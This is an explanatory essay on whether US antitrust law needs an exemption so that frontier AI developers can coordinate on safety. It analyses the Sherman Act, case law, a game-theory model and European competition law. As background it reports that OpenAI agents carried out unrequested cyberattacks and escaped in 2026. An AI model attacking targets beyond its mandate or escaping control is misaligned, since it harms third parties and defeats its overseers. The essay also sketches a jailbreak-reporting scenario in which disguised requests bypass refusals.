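# Whether AI Safety Coordination Needs a Statutory Antitrust Exemption

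## Antitrust law and the argument for an exemption

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the companies that build the most capable AI models to improve them more slowly. He wanted rival companies to agree on part of this among themselves, but US antitrust law, which protects competition, limits such agreements. He wrote that the government would not have to join the companies' discussions, but that it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

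An antitrust exemption is a statute that removes some conduct, wholly or partly, from liability under the antitrust laws. Some AI companies, researchers and legislators want Congress to exempt safety cooperation among frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that build the most capable general-purpose models. Opponents argue that the law already permits genuine safety agreements, that the enforcement agencies can settle doubtful cases by saying how they would treat them, and that an exemption would shield the largest companies from competition.

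Amodei's request was part of a three-step plan. In the first step, each developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing without waiting for others. In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei wrote that some of this is "legally challenging" and will need government support. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. He gave two reasons for urgency. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

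Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company saw no need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. Two of the leading developers thus disagreed publicly about whether the law was an obstacle, or at least about how soon it became one.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The relevant provision, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover much ordinary business, since any contract restrains somebody. The Supreme Court therefore held in *Standard Oil* (1911) that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints. A violation is a felony, punishable by fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, and by up to ten years in prison.

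Section 1 applies only to agreements. A developer that holds back its own model because it thinks the model unsafe has made no agreement, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, concludes that such a decision raises little concern. If the developer promises a rival that it will delay in exchange for the rival's promise, that is an agreement. Courts can infer an agreement from what companies say and do, even if nobody signed anything. A class action filed on 18 September 2026 relies on that possibility. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint rests almost entirely on executives' public statements, including Amodei's request for a waiver.

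Once there is an agreement, courts apply one of two tests. Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, are illegal even if the defendant proves good intentions or good results.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, a case-by-case test that weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Safety does not clearly count as a benefit under this test unless the companies can show that it also improves their products or the market.

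Much therefore depends on which test courts apply. They ordinarily apply the per se rule to output restrictions, which are agreements between competitors to produce, develop or release less than they otherwise would, or to do so later. An agreement to slow AI development at least looks like an output restriction.

The Justice Department can prosecute crimes under the Sherman Act and bring civil suits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil proceedings against the same kinds of agreement. State attorneys general can sue under federal law, and most states have their own antitrust statutes. Private plaintiffs can often sue under those state statutes too, as the FTC notes in its guide to the antitrust laws.

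Federal law also lets anyone whom an illegal agreement has injured in business or property sue for treble damages, which are three times the proven loss, and for a court order to stop the conduct. If subscribers to AI services proved that an agreement had cost them $50 million, the companies would owe them $150 million plus their legal fees. FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws* describes the threat of such damages, together with the cost of defending the suits, as in many instances a far stronger deterrent than criminal sanctions. The Supreme Court held in *Brunswick*, a case about mergers, that private plaintiffs, unlike the government, must show an injury of the type the antitrust laws exist to prevent, so a customer who is merely unhappy with a company's safety policy has no claim.

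Because antitrust law has several enforcers, a "waiver" from federal officials would cover only their own enforcement. They can announce that they will not challenge a certain kind of safety conversation, which is useful because it removes most of the fear of prosecution. But state attorneys general, as Felstead points out, are not bound by federal enforcement discretion, and neither are private plaintiffs. A later administration may also change the policy. Only Congress could remove liability to everybody, so a general request to "the government" for a waiver turns into a debate about a statute.

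### Why safety might need an agreement

Competition usually gives companies a reason to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, gives the standard account of why this incentive might fail in AI. Suppose that several companies are building similar systems and that coming first is worth much more than coming second. Testing takes time and money, so a company that cuts back on it gains on its competitors, which then have a reason to cut back too. Each may end up with a riskier system than it wanted and about the same position as before.

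This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. The table shows this structure. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff, and the second is company B's.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

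If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. So A rushes either way. B reasons the same way, so they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been careful.

Askell and colleagues add the probability *p* that A assigns to B's being careful. It pays A to be careful only if the expected value of doing so is higher. With the numbers above, that requires

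3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) > 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*),

which reduces to 3*p* > 3*p* + 1 and is never true. Even complete trust in B would not help, because A would simply take advantage of it. Now suppose that something lowers the payoff from rushing past a careful rival from 4 to 2. It might be a fine, an angry customer or an inspector. The condition becomes 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), and it holds whenever *p* is greater than one half. In this second game trust is enough, and the companies can build it by talking to each other and letting each other check.

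The difference matters for antitrust. If developers are in the second game, they may only need to exchange information and have some means of verification. If they are in the first, they need commitments with a penalty for breaking them. A binding commitment between rivals about what they will develop, and when, is close to the core of what section 1 prohibits.

Which game AI companies are in is an empirical question, and Askell and colleagues leave open whether AI development produces a collective-action problem at all. They assume at least a moderate advantage to coming first, but acknowledge research finding that latecomers often do better because they can copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes. They also warn that a single-round model makes cooperation look harder than it is. Companies that interact repeatedly can reward care and punish rushing without a contract. This works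 less well if progress is very fast, because there may be few later rounds in which to retaliate.

There are also reasons to think market pressure towards safety is weak here. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is. Many of the people a failure would hurt are not customers, so harming them does not directly reduce the developer's sales. Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the possible damage exceeds everything the company could pay. Drug companies gain from speed as well, yet they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues find it most plausible that regulation, liability and market forces have raised minimum safety standards in that industry. This suggests rules that bind all AI developers as an alternative to agreements among them.

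The payoff table also describes a price war if "is careful" becomes "keeps prices high" and "rushes" becomes "cuts prices", a parallel that advocates of an exemption tend to overlook. The companies get 1 each when they could have had 3, but their customers benefit from the lower prices, and antitrust law exists to stop the companies from agreeing to raise them. Showing that developers would all prefer to slow down together therefore doesn't show that the public should let them. The safety case differs because racing may harm outsiders, and the argument for any particular agreement has to depend on that harm.

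### Acting alone and competing on safety

None of this proves that rivals must make agreements with one another. A developer can test more, publish its findings and delay its releases on its own. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents escaped in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and it did not need a commitment from any rival to do so.

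Amodei has long argued that companies can compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls this the "Race to the Top" and describes one way it works. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies take much more interest in the practice. If he is right, a company can change what its rivals do by acting alone, without any agreement that section 1 would cover. But this is his account of his own company's influence, and he does not claim that the mechanism is enough. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and in the same essay he proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself.

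The usual reply is that a company can take minor precautions alone but can't be expected to give up its lead. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition which, Axios reported, said that no developer could step back unilaterally under "intense competitive pressure". Anthropic's research institute had argued in June that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in front. These statements are good evidence of what people inside the companies believe, but weaker evidence that the belief is true, since it is also convenient for a company to say it would step back if the others did.

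Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, cites the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead suggests this was because none could be confident that others would follow. At least one developer, Anthropic, may have had a simpler reason. Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in 2026 that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. A company with that view would have had no reason to pause even if it were confident that others would, so a collective-action problem would not explain its decision.

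The case for agreement is strongest when a safety measure would make a company give up months of its lead to a competitor that will use the time, and weak when the measure takes little time or money or attracts customers and recruits.

### Four kinds of cooperation

"Safety cooperation" covers activities that differ considerably in how much they need an agreement and how they affect competition. Most of the debate concerns four kinds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists more, including pooling computing power and jointly building models for use in tests.

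**Sharing information about threats and flaws.** Developers can tell each other about new attack methods, dangerous model behaviours and near misses. A developer could often publish this information without any agreement, but publishing an unrepaired flaw also informs attackers. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share such information.

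In joint testing, developers design tests together or examine each other's models, so that one company can catch problems another has missed. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, using ones they had already released. Testing a rival's unreleased model would catch problems earlier, but it would also show the tester what the rival is about to sell.

Under common standards, developers agree on shared evaluation methods or on safeguards that every model of a certain capability should have. This sets a minimum that no participant can undercut and lets outsiders compare results.

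In a **coordinated slowdown**, frontier developers agree to delay, pause or limit the development or release of more capable models. For example, if one developer finds a dangerous capability in a certain type of model, they might all stop work on that type until they know how to control it.

The first three can leave each company free to decide what it builds and when it sells it, whereas a slowdown restricts those decisions. In practice the categories overlap. A common standard that forbids releasing a model until it passes a test no model can yet pass is in effect a slowdown, and a conversation about a newly discovered flaw can easily turn to the date of the next launch. Amodei's request is also hard to classify, because the waiver was to cover "conversations" while the second step of his plan included limits on the rate of progress.

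### The argument in five premises

With the law and the incentives in view, the argument for an exemption comes to this:

1. Some valuable safety measures need agreement among rival developers.
2. Those agreements are illegal under current antitrust law, or their legality is unclear.
3. The legal risk deters companies from making them.
4. Agency guidance and existing statutes cannot cure the problem.
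5. An exemption would do more good than harm.

Advocates need all five premises to be true of the same conduct. The first is easiest to establish for a coordinated slowdown, where the need for agreement is clearest, and the fifth for reports of security flaws, where the danger to competition is smallest. Combining these examples does not support an exemption for either kind of conduct. Advocates must still show that the fifth premise holds for a slowdown and that the second holds for sharing security flaws.

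People on different sides reject different premises. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, disputes much of the second in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that developers have more room for collective safety work than the talk of a waiver suggests. Altman's reply to Amodei counts against the third, at least for the early stages of cooperation. Felstead accepts the first three, with the qualification that many agreements would survive a challenge, but he thinks policymakers already have most of the tools they need. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse". This charge about motive bears mainly on the fifth premise, because a company that wants protection from competition will use an exemption differently from one that wants to share test results. It does not settle the second or the third,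 because a company with bad motives can still be right about what the law says.

### Unclear law and prohibitive law

The second premise is that the law is unclear about conduct that is in fact lawful, or that it forbids conduct it ought to allow. People on both sides of the debate often merge these two claims.

The first claim is that antitrust law has a chilling effect, meaning that companies forgo lawful and useful conduct because they fear liability or the cost of defending a lawsuit. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that uncertainty can deter developers from cooperation that would probably survive a legal challenge. If that is right, the remedy is to tell companies what existing law permits. The agencies can publish guidance, or the Justice Department can tell a particular group of companies whether it intends to challenge their plan. Agency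 statements do not stop private suits, so Congress could still help by confirming that the conduct is lawful and making it cheaper to defend.

The second claim calls for a change in the law. If a slowdown is an illegal output restriction, even clear guidance will not make it legal, and a federal promise not to enforce the law will leave states and private plaintiffs free to sue. Congress could permit the agreement, or it could order developers to slow down under conditions it sets. Felstead observes that such an order would remove most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a binding statute is not conspiring with its rivals. The order would serve the same end as an exemption without the agreement that is necessary according to the first premise.

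Anthropic has asked for clarification of antitrust law and, later, for a waiver from it. In a 2024 submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, it asked regulators to issue guidance on what safety coordination was permissible "given current antitrust laws" (quoted in Felstead 2025). Two years later, Amodei asked for a waiver, which makes sense only if some of the conversations he had in mind were unlawful or too risky to hold without one.

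The two claims are easy to confuse in the case of a coordinated slowdown. Companies can truthfully say that the law is unclear, because it is uncertain how a court would classify a slowdown. But resolving that uncertainty would not necessarily help them. If a group of developers asked the Justice Department about a planned slowdown, the Department might clearly answer that it would sue.

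## Safety cooperation that current law probably permits

Current law probably permits developers to report flaws to one another, test each other's models and agree on common tests, and there seems to be little serious doubt that such agreements are legal.

Courts would probably judge all three under the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) wrote that it takes special care not to condemn a type of agreement out of hand until judges have "considerable experience" with it. Judges have almost no experience with agreements on AI safety testing. Defendants can still lose under the rule of reason.

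### The rule of reason, step by step

In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a framework that shifts the burden of proof between the parties. The plaintiff must first prove that the agreement substantially harms competition in a way that hurts consumers in the relevant market, which is roughly the set of products that buyers treat as substitutes. The plaintiff can do this directly, by showing higher prices, lower output or worse quality, or indirectly, by showing market power (the ability to raise prices profitably by selling less) and some evidence that the agreement harms competition.

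Plaintiffs can lose at this point, as they did against American Express, which barred shops from steering its cardholders towards cards with lower fees. The federal government and several states proved that the fees it charged shops had risen, but the Supreme Court required proof of harm across the whole market, including cardholders, and the number of card transactions had grown by 30% in five years. Plaintiffs challenging an agreement between rivals have a somewhat easier start, because the Court has not always required them to define the market precisely.

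If the plaintiff proves harm, the defendant must show a benefit to competition, such as a better, cheaper or new product. The plaintiff can then argue that the companies could reasonably have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

*Alston* went through all these stages. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, capped what colleges could give their athletes. The athletes proved harm easily, because the NCAA's members dominated the market for top college players and did not deny that the caps held down what players received. The NCAA answered that fans value amateur sport as distinct from professional sport. The trial judge partly accepted this and upheld limits on payments unrelated to education. But the athletes showed that colleges could offer graduate scholarships and paid internships without driving fans away, so the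 judge struck down the caps on those benefits. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling.

The Supreme Court wrote in *Alston* that antitrust law does not require businesses to use "anything like the least restrictive ..." (quoted in Alston & Bird 2021). A plaintiff whose only argument is that a joint safety test could have been slightly less restrictive will therefore probably fail.

The law is less settled when the plaintiff cannot show a better way. The framework in *American Express* has no further step. In *Alston*, however, the Supreme Court denied that the steps were a "rote checklist" and quoted an earlier ruling that the factfinder "weighs all of the circumstances". In *Epic v. Apple* (2023), the federal appeals court that covers California required trial judges to go on to weigh the harm against the benefit. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all headquartered there, so they should expect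 judges to take this extra step.

At the second stage, developers would have to present safety as an improvement to their products, and many buyers would pay more for a model that resists misuse. Developers may not argue that competition itself is dangerous, a defense the Supreme Court rejected in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). It is less clear whether they could cite the protection of people who buy nothing from them, and a court might give that argument little weight. But developers need no justification if the plaintiff fails to prove harm to competition, so their best defense is to show that the cooperation did not affect any company's prices, output or plans. This defense works even if the judge gives no weight to the danger from AI.

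### Limits that a joint project needs

Joint projects usually need rules that restrict the participants. Under the ancillary restraints doctrine, courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a lawful joint project, even if the same restriction would be illegal per se on its own. The classic case is the sale of a business. A buyer will pay little for a bakery's reputation if the seller can open another bakery next door, so courts have long accepted a seller's promise not to compete nearby for a while.

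In guidelines from 2000, which Felstead quotes, the Justice Department and the FTC required that the limit be "reasonably related" to the project and "reasonably necessary to achieve its procompetitive benefits". They also required a real integration of the companies' activities, meaning the companies had to combine some work or resources rather than merely promise to restrain themselves. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, but the doctrine comes from the courts and still applies.

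Suppose two developers set up a joint team to look for deceptive behavior in their models. They agree that team members will keep what they see confidential, that neither company will train its models on the other's outputs, and that team members will stay out of product planning until the tests end. These limits make the project possible, because neither company would otherwise give the other access to its models. A promise never to hire each other's researchers would be much harder to defend, since the joint team can work without it.

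The doctrine does not protect every restriction that might help fund safety. Felstead gives the example of developers who agree not to undercut each other's prices so that all of them can afford safety research. Companies can do that research together while still competing on price, so a court would probably treat the agreement as price fixing. In *Alston*, the Supreme Court quoted an appeals court's comparison with McDonald's franchises, which may cooperate to release a new hamburger, but this does not entitle them to agree on counter workers' wages.

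### When sharing information is illegal

Competitors can break antitrust law by exchanging information, even if none of them promises to act on it. A company that knows what its rivals will charge or launch next has less reason to cut its own price or release its own product sooner. Courts look for that effect, as three cases show.

In *Container Corporation* (1969), companies that made about 90% of the cardboard boxes in the southeastern United States told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. They had not agreed to stick to those prices. The Supreme Court still found a violation, because a few sellers dominated the market, one company's boxes were much like another's, and the exchange tended to keep prices close together.

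*United States Gypsum* (1978) concerned plasterboard manufacturers who telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering. The Court held that such exchanges are not illegal per se, because they sometimes make a market more competitive, and that their legality depends mainly on the industry's structure and the kind of information exchanged. It also required proof of intent for a criminal conviction, reasoning that cautious executives might otherwise avoid useful, lawful conduct that came close to the legal limit. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes this part of the opinion.

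In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a suit against fourteen oil companies over their sharing of salary data, which a trial judge had dismissed. The companies allegedly employed 80 to 90% of the industry's professional and technical workers. The data covered current and future pay, employees could not see it, and the companies met regularly to discuss it. The court allowed the suit to proceed even though the companies shared the data through a consultant.

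From these cases one can draw up a rough guide for AI developers:

| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | How an attack works, how to repair a flaw | Prices, launch dates, planned features, computing budgets |
| **Age** | Closed incidents, older models | Current and future plans |
| **Detail** | Anonymous reports, industry totals | Figures for one named company |
| **Access** | Customers can see it too | Only rivals can see it |
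| **Market** | Many sellers | A few leading sellers |

A useful warning about a flaw looks risky on most of these rows because it is new, specific, hidden from the public, and shared between a few large companies. It is low-risk almost entirely because of its subject. The Justice Department and the FTC also relied on subject matter in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, quoted by Brookings. They described information about cyber threats as "very technical in nature" and very different from prices, output or business plans, and thought sharing it was highly unlikely to reduce competition.

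The analogy has a limit, because AI developers compete on technology. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), a study of European law, lists details of a company's technology and research program among the things rivals should be careful about exchanging. A method for training a cheaper model is as technical as a method for attacking one, and it may be the most commercially sensitive thing a developer knows. The safer category is therefore limited to the technical information a recipient needs to find or repair a danger.

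### Reporting a way around a model's safeguards

A researcher at one developer finds that disguising a request in a certain way makes the company's model give instructions it should refuse to give. The same method works on two rivals' models. The company sends both rivals a description of the method, sample prompts and its fix, under a standing arrangement for all three to share such information with one another.

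A customer who sued over this agreement would have to explain how it had raised prices, cut output or made the models worse. The customer's best argument is that developers compete on safeguards and have less reason to look for flaws if their rivals also get the results. But each developer still has to protect its own model and can still build better safeguards than its rivals, and the shared results have improved two other products. The customer would very probably fail at the first stage, and the agreement carries about as little antitrust risk as an agreement between competitors can.

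The legal analysis changes if the company adds that it is holding back its next model until March because of the flaw. The rivals do not need that date to repair anything, and they learn from it that they can take their time. If they reply that they will wait too, the three companies have gone beyond sharing a report and are restricting output.

Companies commonly keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, and they can reasonably agree to do so for a short time. But an agreement never to tell customers which models had the flaw would be risky, because buyers could no longer compare the products. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld a finding against dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays that insurers wanted to use to check whether treatment was necessary.

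### Testing a rival's model

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's released models, as Felstead describes, and then published the findings. Testing a product already on sale reveals little about a rival's future plans, and customers could read the same findings. Neither company promised to change or delay anything. It is difficult to see what harm to competition a plaintiff could allege, so the exercise was almost certainly lawful.

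Tests of unreleased models would be harder to defend. If each company knew roughly what the other was about to sell, and could guess when, both might compete less hard. A plaintiff would have at least part of a case, because there are few frontier developers and a court might find that together they have market power.

The companies would answer that they repair dangerous faults before customers receive the model, which makes it a better product. The plaintiff would likely reply that an independent evaluator could do the testing, and Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators strengthens that reply. The companies might still show that a rival's researchers find faults that outsiders miss, because they have built similar models and seen them fail. That would depend on the evidence, and the plaintiff has the burden of proving that independent testing would work reasonably well.

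The companies would probably win an antitrust case if they set sensible limits, such as confining access to a small group of safety staff, keeping launch dates and prices out of the files, and barring the testers from passing anything to product teams. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026), Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, recommends safeguards of this type for information sharing generally, including access controls and independent administrators.

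The arrangement becomes dangerous if release requires the tester's approval, because each company would then have a say over when its competitor may sell. Hua and Belfield see a similar danger in an informal "heads-up", in which one developer shows another its planned release and invites safety objections. The notice reveals future plans, and the conversation that follows gives the two developers an opportunity to agree on a delay. Hua and Belfield suggest instead sending the material to an independent standards body, which would apply published criteria.

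### A common test for dangerous capabilities

Several developers write a shared test of whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. They agree on how to run and score it, but each company publishes its own results and decides for itself how to respond to a bad score.

A small developer might complain that the test is expensive or suits the way the largest companies build their models, but it can ignore a voluntary standard or propose another one. Customers also gain a new way to compare models. Abbott regards common testing methods and safety standards for AI as ordinarily good for competition. He does not think a standard is anticompetitive just because it influences product design, as nearly all standards do. He would judge the developers by whether they use the process for legitimate technical aims or to exclude rivals without sound justification. On these facts, the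 developers who set the standard would very probably win. Congress has also given some standard-setting bodies partial statutory protection.

A joint refusal to deal with companies outside the standard would make this agreement risky. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models and also sell computing power to other AI companies. If they agreed to refuse it to any developer that had not adopted the test, they could drive that developer out of business without showing that its models were dangerous. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court left room for the per se rule where companies that boycott a rival have market power or control something the rival needs in order to compete. Courts have seen safety standards used this way before, so a judge would not accept the refusal just because the companies called it a safety measure.

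### How much uncertainty remains

Felstead wrote in 2025 that courts would perhaps uphold most safety collaborations if anyone challenged them, and that joint testing and incident reports may be unlikely to raise serious concerns. He still expects legal uncertainty to deter developers, because the expense and reputational damage of an investigation may outweigh whatever they would gain from cooperating.

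The rule of reason depends heavily on facts that are expensive to establish. The *Alston* case took years of pretrial proceedings and a ten-day trial before the judge decided which of the NCAA's limits were lawful. The plaintiff in *Todd* got past dismissal even though an intermediary had handled the data.

Frontier developers also lack a defense that smaller companies often have. Courts can quickly approve a joint venture whose participants hold a small share of the market, and in *Alston* the Supreme Court cited with approval a ruling on a group of moving companies with about 6%. The withdrawn guidelines from 2000, which were only agency guidance, offered one safe harbor to collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20% and another to joint research if at least three independent rival efforts existed. Felstead concedes that neither safe harbor would help frontier developers much.

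Felstead's argument is weaker on what this uncertainty has already prevented. In his March 2026 article, he raises only the possibility that OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 exercise to released models because they feared scrutiny. The companies had an obvious commercial reason to do so, since few businesses want to show an unfinished product to their closest competitor, and an antitrust exemption would not remove that reason.

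The legal doubt also varies widely by activity. It is slight for reports of flaws, but real for standards that carry penalties and for tests of unreleased models, where the tester can infer commercial plans from the model itself. In all these cases, much of the doubt comes from details that the companies can choose, such as who sees the results or whether anyone mentions a launch date. Careful drafting will not rule out a lawsuit, but every large joint venture in the United States faces some risk of one. To justify an exemption on this ground, advocates would need to show that the risk is worse for AI developers than for others, or that losing cooperation on AI safety harms society more than losing it in other fields. The second claim is plausible if the dangers are as great as the developers believe.

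In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published unnamed antitrust experts' answers to the harder question of how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most of those who replied opposed an exemption. One wrote that "general rule of reason analysis can handle the current need for legitimate cooperation". The Chamber, a business lobby, did not report how many experts answered, so the answers can't be treated as a survey of the profession. Several of the same experts wanted guidance from the agencies, which suggests they don't think the law is perfectly clear. Abbott also asks for guidance because he expects companies to forgo useful projects when the rules are ambiguous. That is close to Felstead's position, and it supports clarifying the law more than changing it.

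Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed in September 2026 that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). This suggests that the companies' lawyers considered some of the work legally safe enough to begin, though it does not prove that the work is legal.

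### The comparison with European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the counterpart of section 1 of the Sherman Act. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its third exempts those that meet four conditions: the agreement brings an economic or technical benefit, consumers receive a fair share of that benefit, the restrictions are indispensable to it, and competition remains in a substantial part of the market. Hua and Belfield examined fourteen proposed forms of AI cooperation under Article 101 and concluded that, if carefully structured, these should not raise serious concerns.

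European law is stricter than American law about whether companies could have used a less harmful method. In the US, the plaintiff has to prove that such a method was available, and the companies need not have chosen the least harmful one. Under Article 101, the companies must show that the restriction was indispensable. Hua and Belfield therefore doubt that rival developers could justify monitoring each other if an independent research institute could do it. The same monitoring might well survive in an American court, at least if the companies could show that rivals do it better than an institute would.

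The European version of the ancillary restraints doctrine is narrower as well. Companies that lend each other staff for joint safety research may exchange information for the project only if the project would be impossible without it, not just more difficult.

The two systems are closer on common standards. An American lawyer would give developers much the same advice as Hua and Belfield, who recommend leaving everyone free to use other standards, letting all affected competitors take part, following an open procedure and offering access on fair and non-discriminatory terms.

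Europe may be more receptive to safety as a benefit. In 1994 the European Commission approved a joint venture in car glass partly because the new glass would protect drivers. But Hua and Belfield warn that on a narrow reading only economic efficiencies count, and that developers would struggle to prove and quantify security gains. They applied guidelines that the Commission replaced in 2023, so some details are out of date, but the four conditions are in the treaty and have not changed.

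American developers with customers in Europe have to comply with Article 101 whatever Congress does, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. A developer that now avoids testing a rival's unreleased model for fear of competition law would still fear it after Congress passed an exemption, unless it stopped selling in Europe or designed the tests to meet the stricter European rule.

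## Agreements to slow or delay AI development

A coordinated slowdown is the kind of safety cooperation that US antitrust law is most likely to forbid. If a judge classified it as an ordinary output restriction, the companies would lose without a chance to justify it.

### Output restrictions and slower progress

Companies that agree to make less of something usually want to raise its price. If every cement producer cuts production by a tenth, buyers compete for what remains and pay more, much as they would if the producers had fixed the price directly. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which Felstead quotes, the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily hold both price-fixing and agreements to limit output illegal per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

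Felstead also counts limits on developing a product as output restrictions, and a coordinated slowdown fits that description. It differs from a typical output restriction, though, in which companies sell fewer units of an existing product. Developers who delayed their next models could sell as many subscriptions as before, but their customers would lose improvements.

There is little case law on agreements to improve products more slowly. The closest American precedent is probably the Justice Department's 1969 suit against the four largest US carmakers and their trade association, which accused them of jointly holding back pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court decided which legal test applied. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI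 developers would differ from the carmakers in holding back a technology they think dangerous rather than one that would have protected the public. But in both cases the enforcers objected to rivals agreeing on how far or how fast to improve their products, which AI developers would also be doing.

Judges assess some output restrictions under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. *Board of Regents* concerned a limit on how many football games each college could sell to television. The Court applied the rule of reason because teams cannot play each other unless they agree on some things, such as the rules of the game. It still struck down the limit, because limiting broadcasts did nothing to make the games possible. AI developers would struggle to argue for the rule of reason on the same ground, because each of them can build a model without any rival's consent.

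Felstead's 2025 paper mentions that courts may also avoid the per se rule when they lack experience with the type of arrangement. The Court said in *Board of Regents* that it was not relying on inexperience, although it has given it weight in other cases, including *Alston*. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued that judges knew too little about health care to condemn the agreement per se. The Court replied that the rule against price fixing is the same in every industry. Customers suing over a slowdown would similarly argue that judges have experience with agreements to restrict production, even if AI is new to them. The developers would have to show that a pause after a failed safety test is a new type of agreement, and I expect courts would disagree on that.

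### Engineers, dentists and public safety

Even under the rule of reason, developers would have to deal with the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. A city that wanted a bridge therefore could not compare engineers' prices. If it disliked the chosen engineer's fee, it had to drop that engineer and start again with another.

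The Justice Department sued, and the society defended its rule as a safety measure. It argued that competitive bidding would lead clients to pick the cheapest engineers, who would skimp on the work and produce structures that endangered the public.

The trial judge did not decide whether any of this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it made no difference. The Court called the society's defense a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, defendants may argue that their agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Act. The Court accepted that price competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective goods. But it reasoned that many other products, such as cars, drugs and aircraft parts, can also kill people if they are badly made, and that an exception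 for dangerous products would come close to repealing the Act.

The usual argument for a slowdown is that racing leads developers to cut corners on safety, which endangers the public, so they should agree to race less. The safety defense that the Supreme Court rejected in *Professional Engineers* had the same structure. The Court wrote that any exceptions to the policy of competition have to come from Congress. The case is therefore the best authority for people who want a statute, since judges could not accept the safety defense even if the danger were real.

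Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are "not parties to any transaction". The second reason does little to distinguish AI from bridge-building, since most people who cross a bridge did not hire its engineer either. The size of the danger is a better distinction, though the reasoning in the opinion does not depend on it. A judge who believed a particular model could kill millions of people would surely look for a way to uphold an agreement not to release it. The same judge might not do so for a slowdown lasting years, since most of the delayed models would be harmless.

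The opinion leaves some room for narrower rules. The engineers' ban covered both simple and complicated projects, and both experienced and inexperienced clients. The Court also accepted that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition by regulating it. An agreement not to release models that give usable instructions for a biological weapon would therefore be easier to defend than an agreement to halve the speed at which everyone's models improve.

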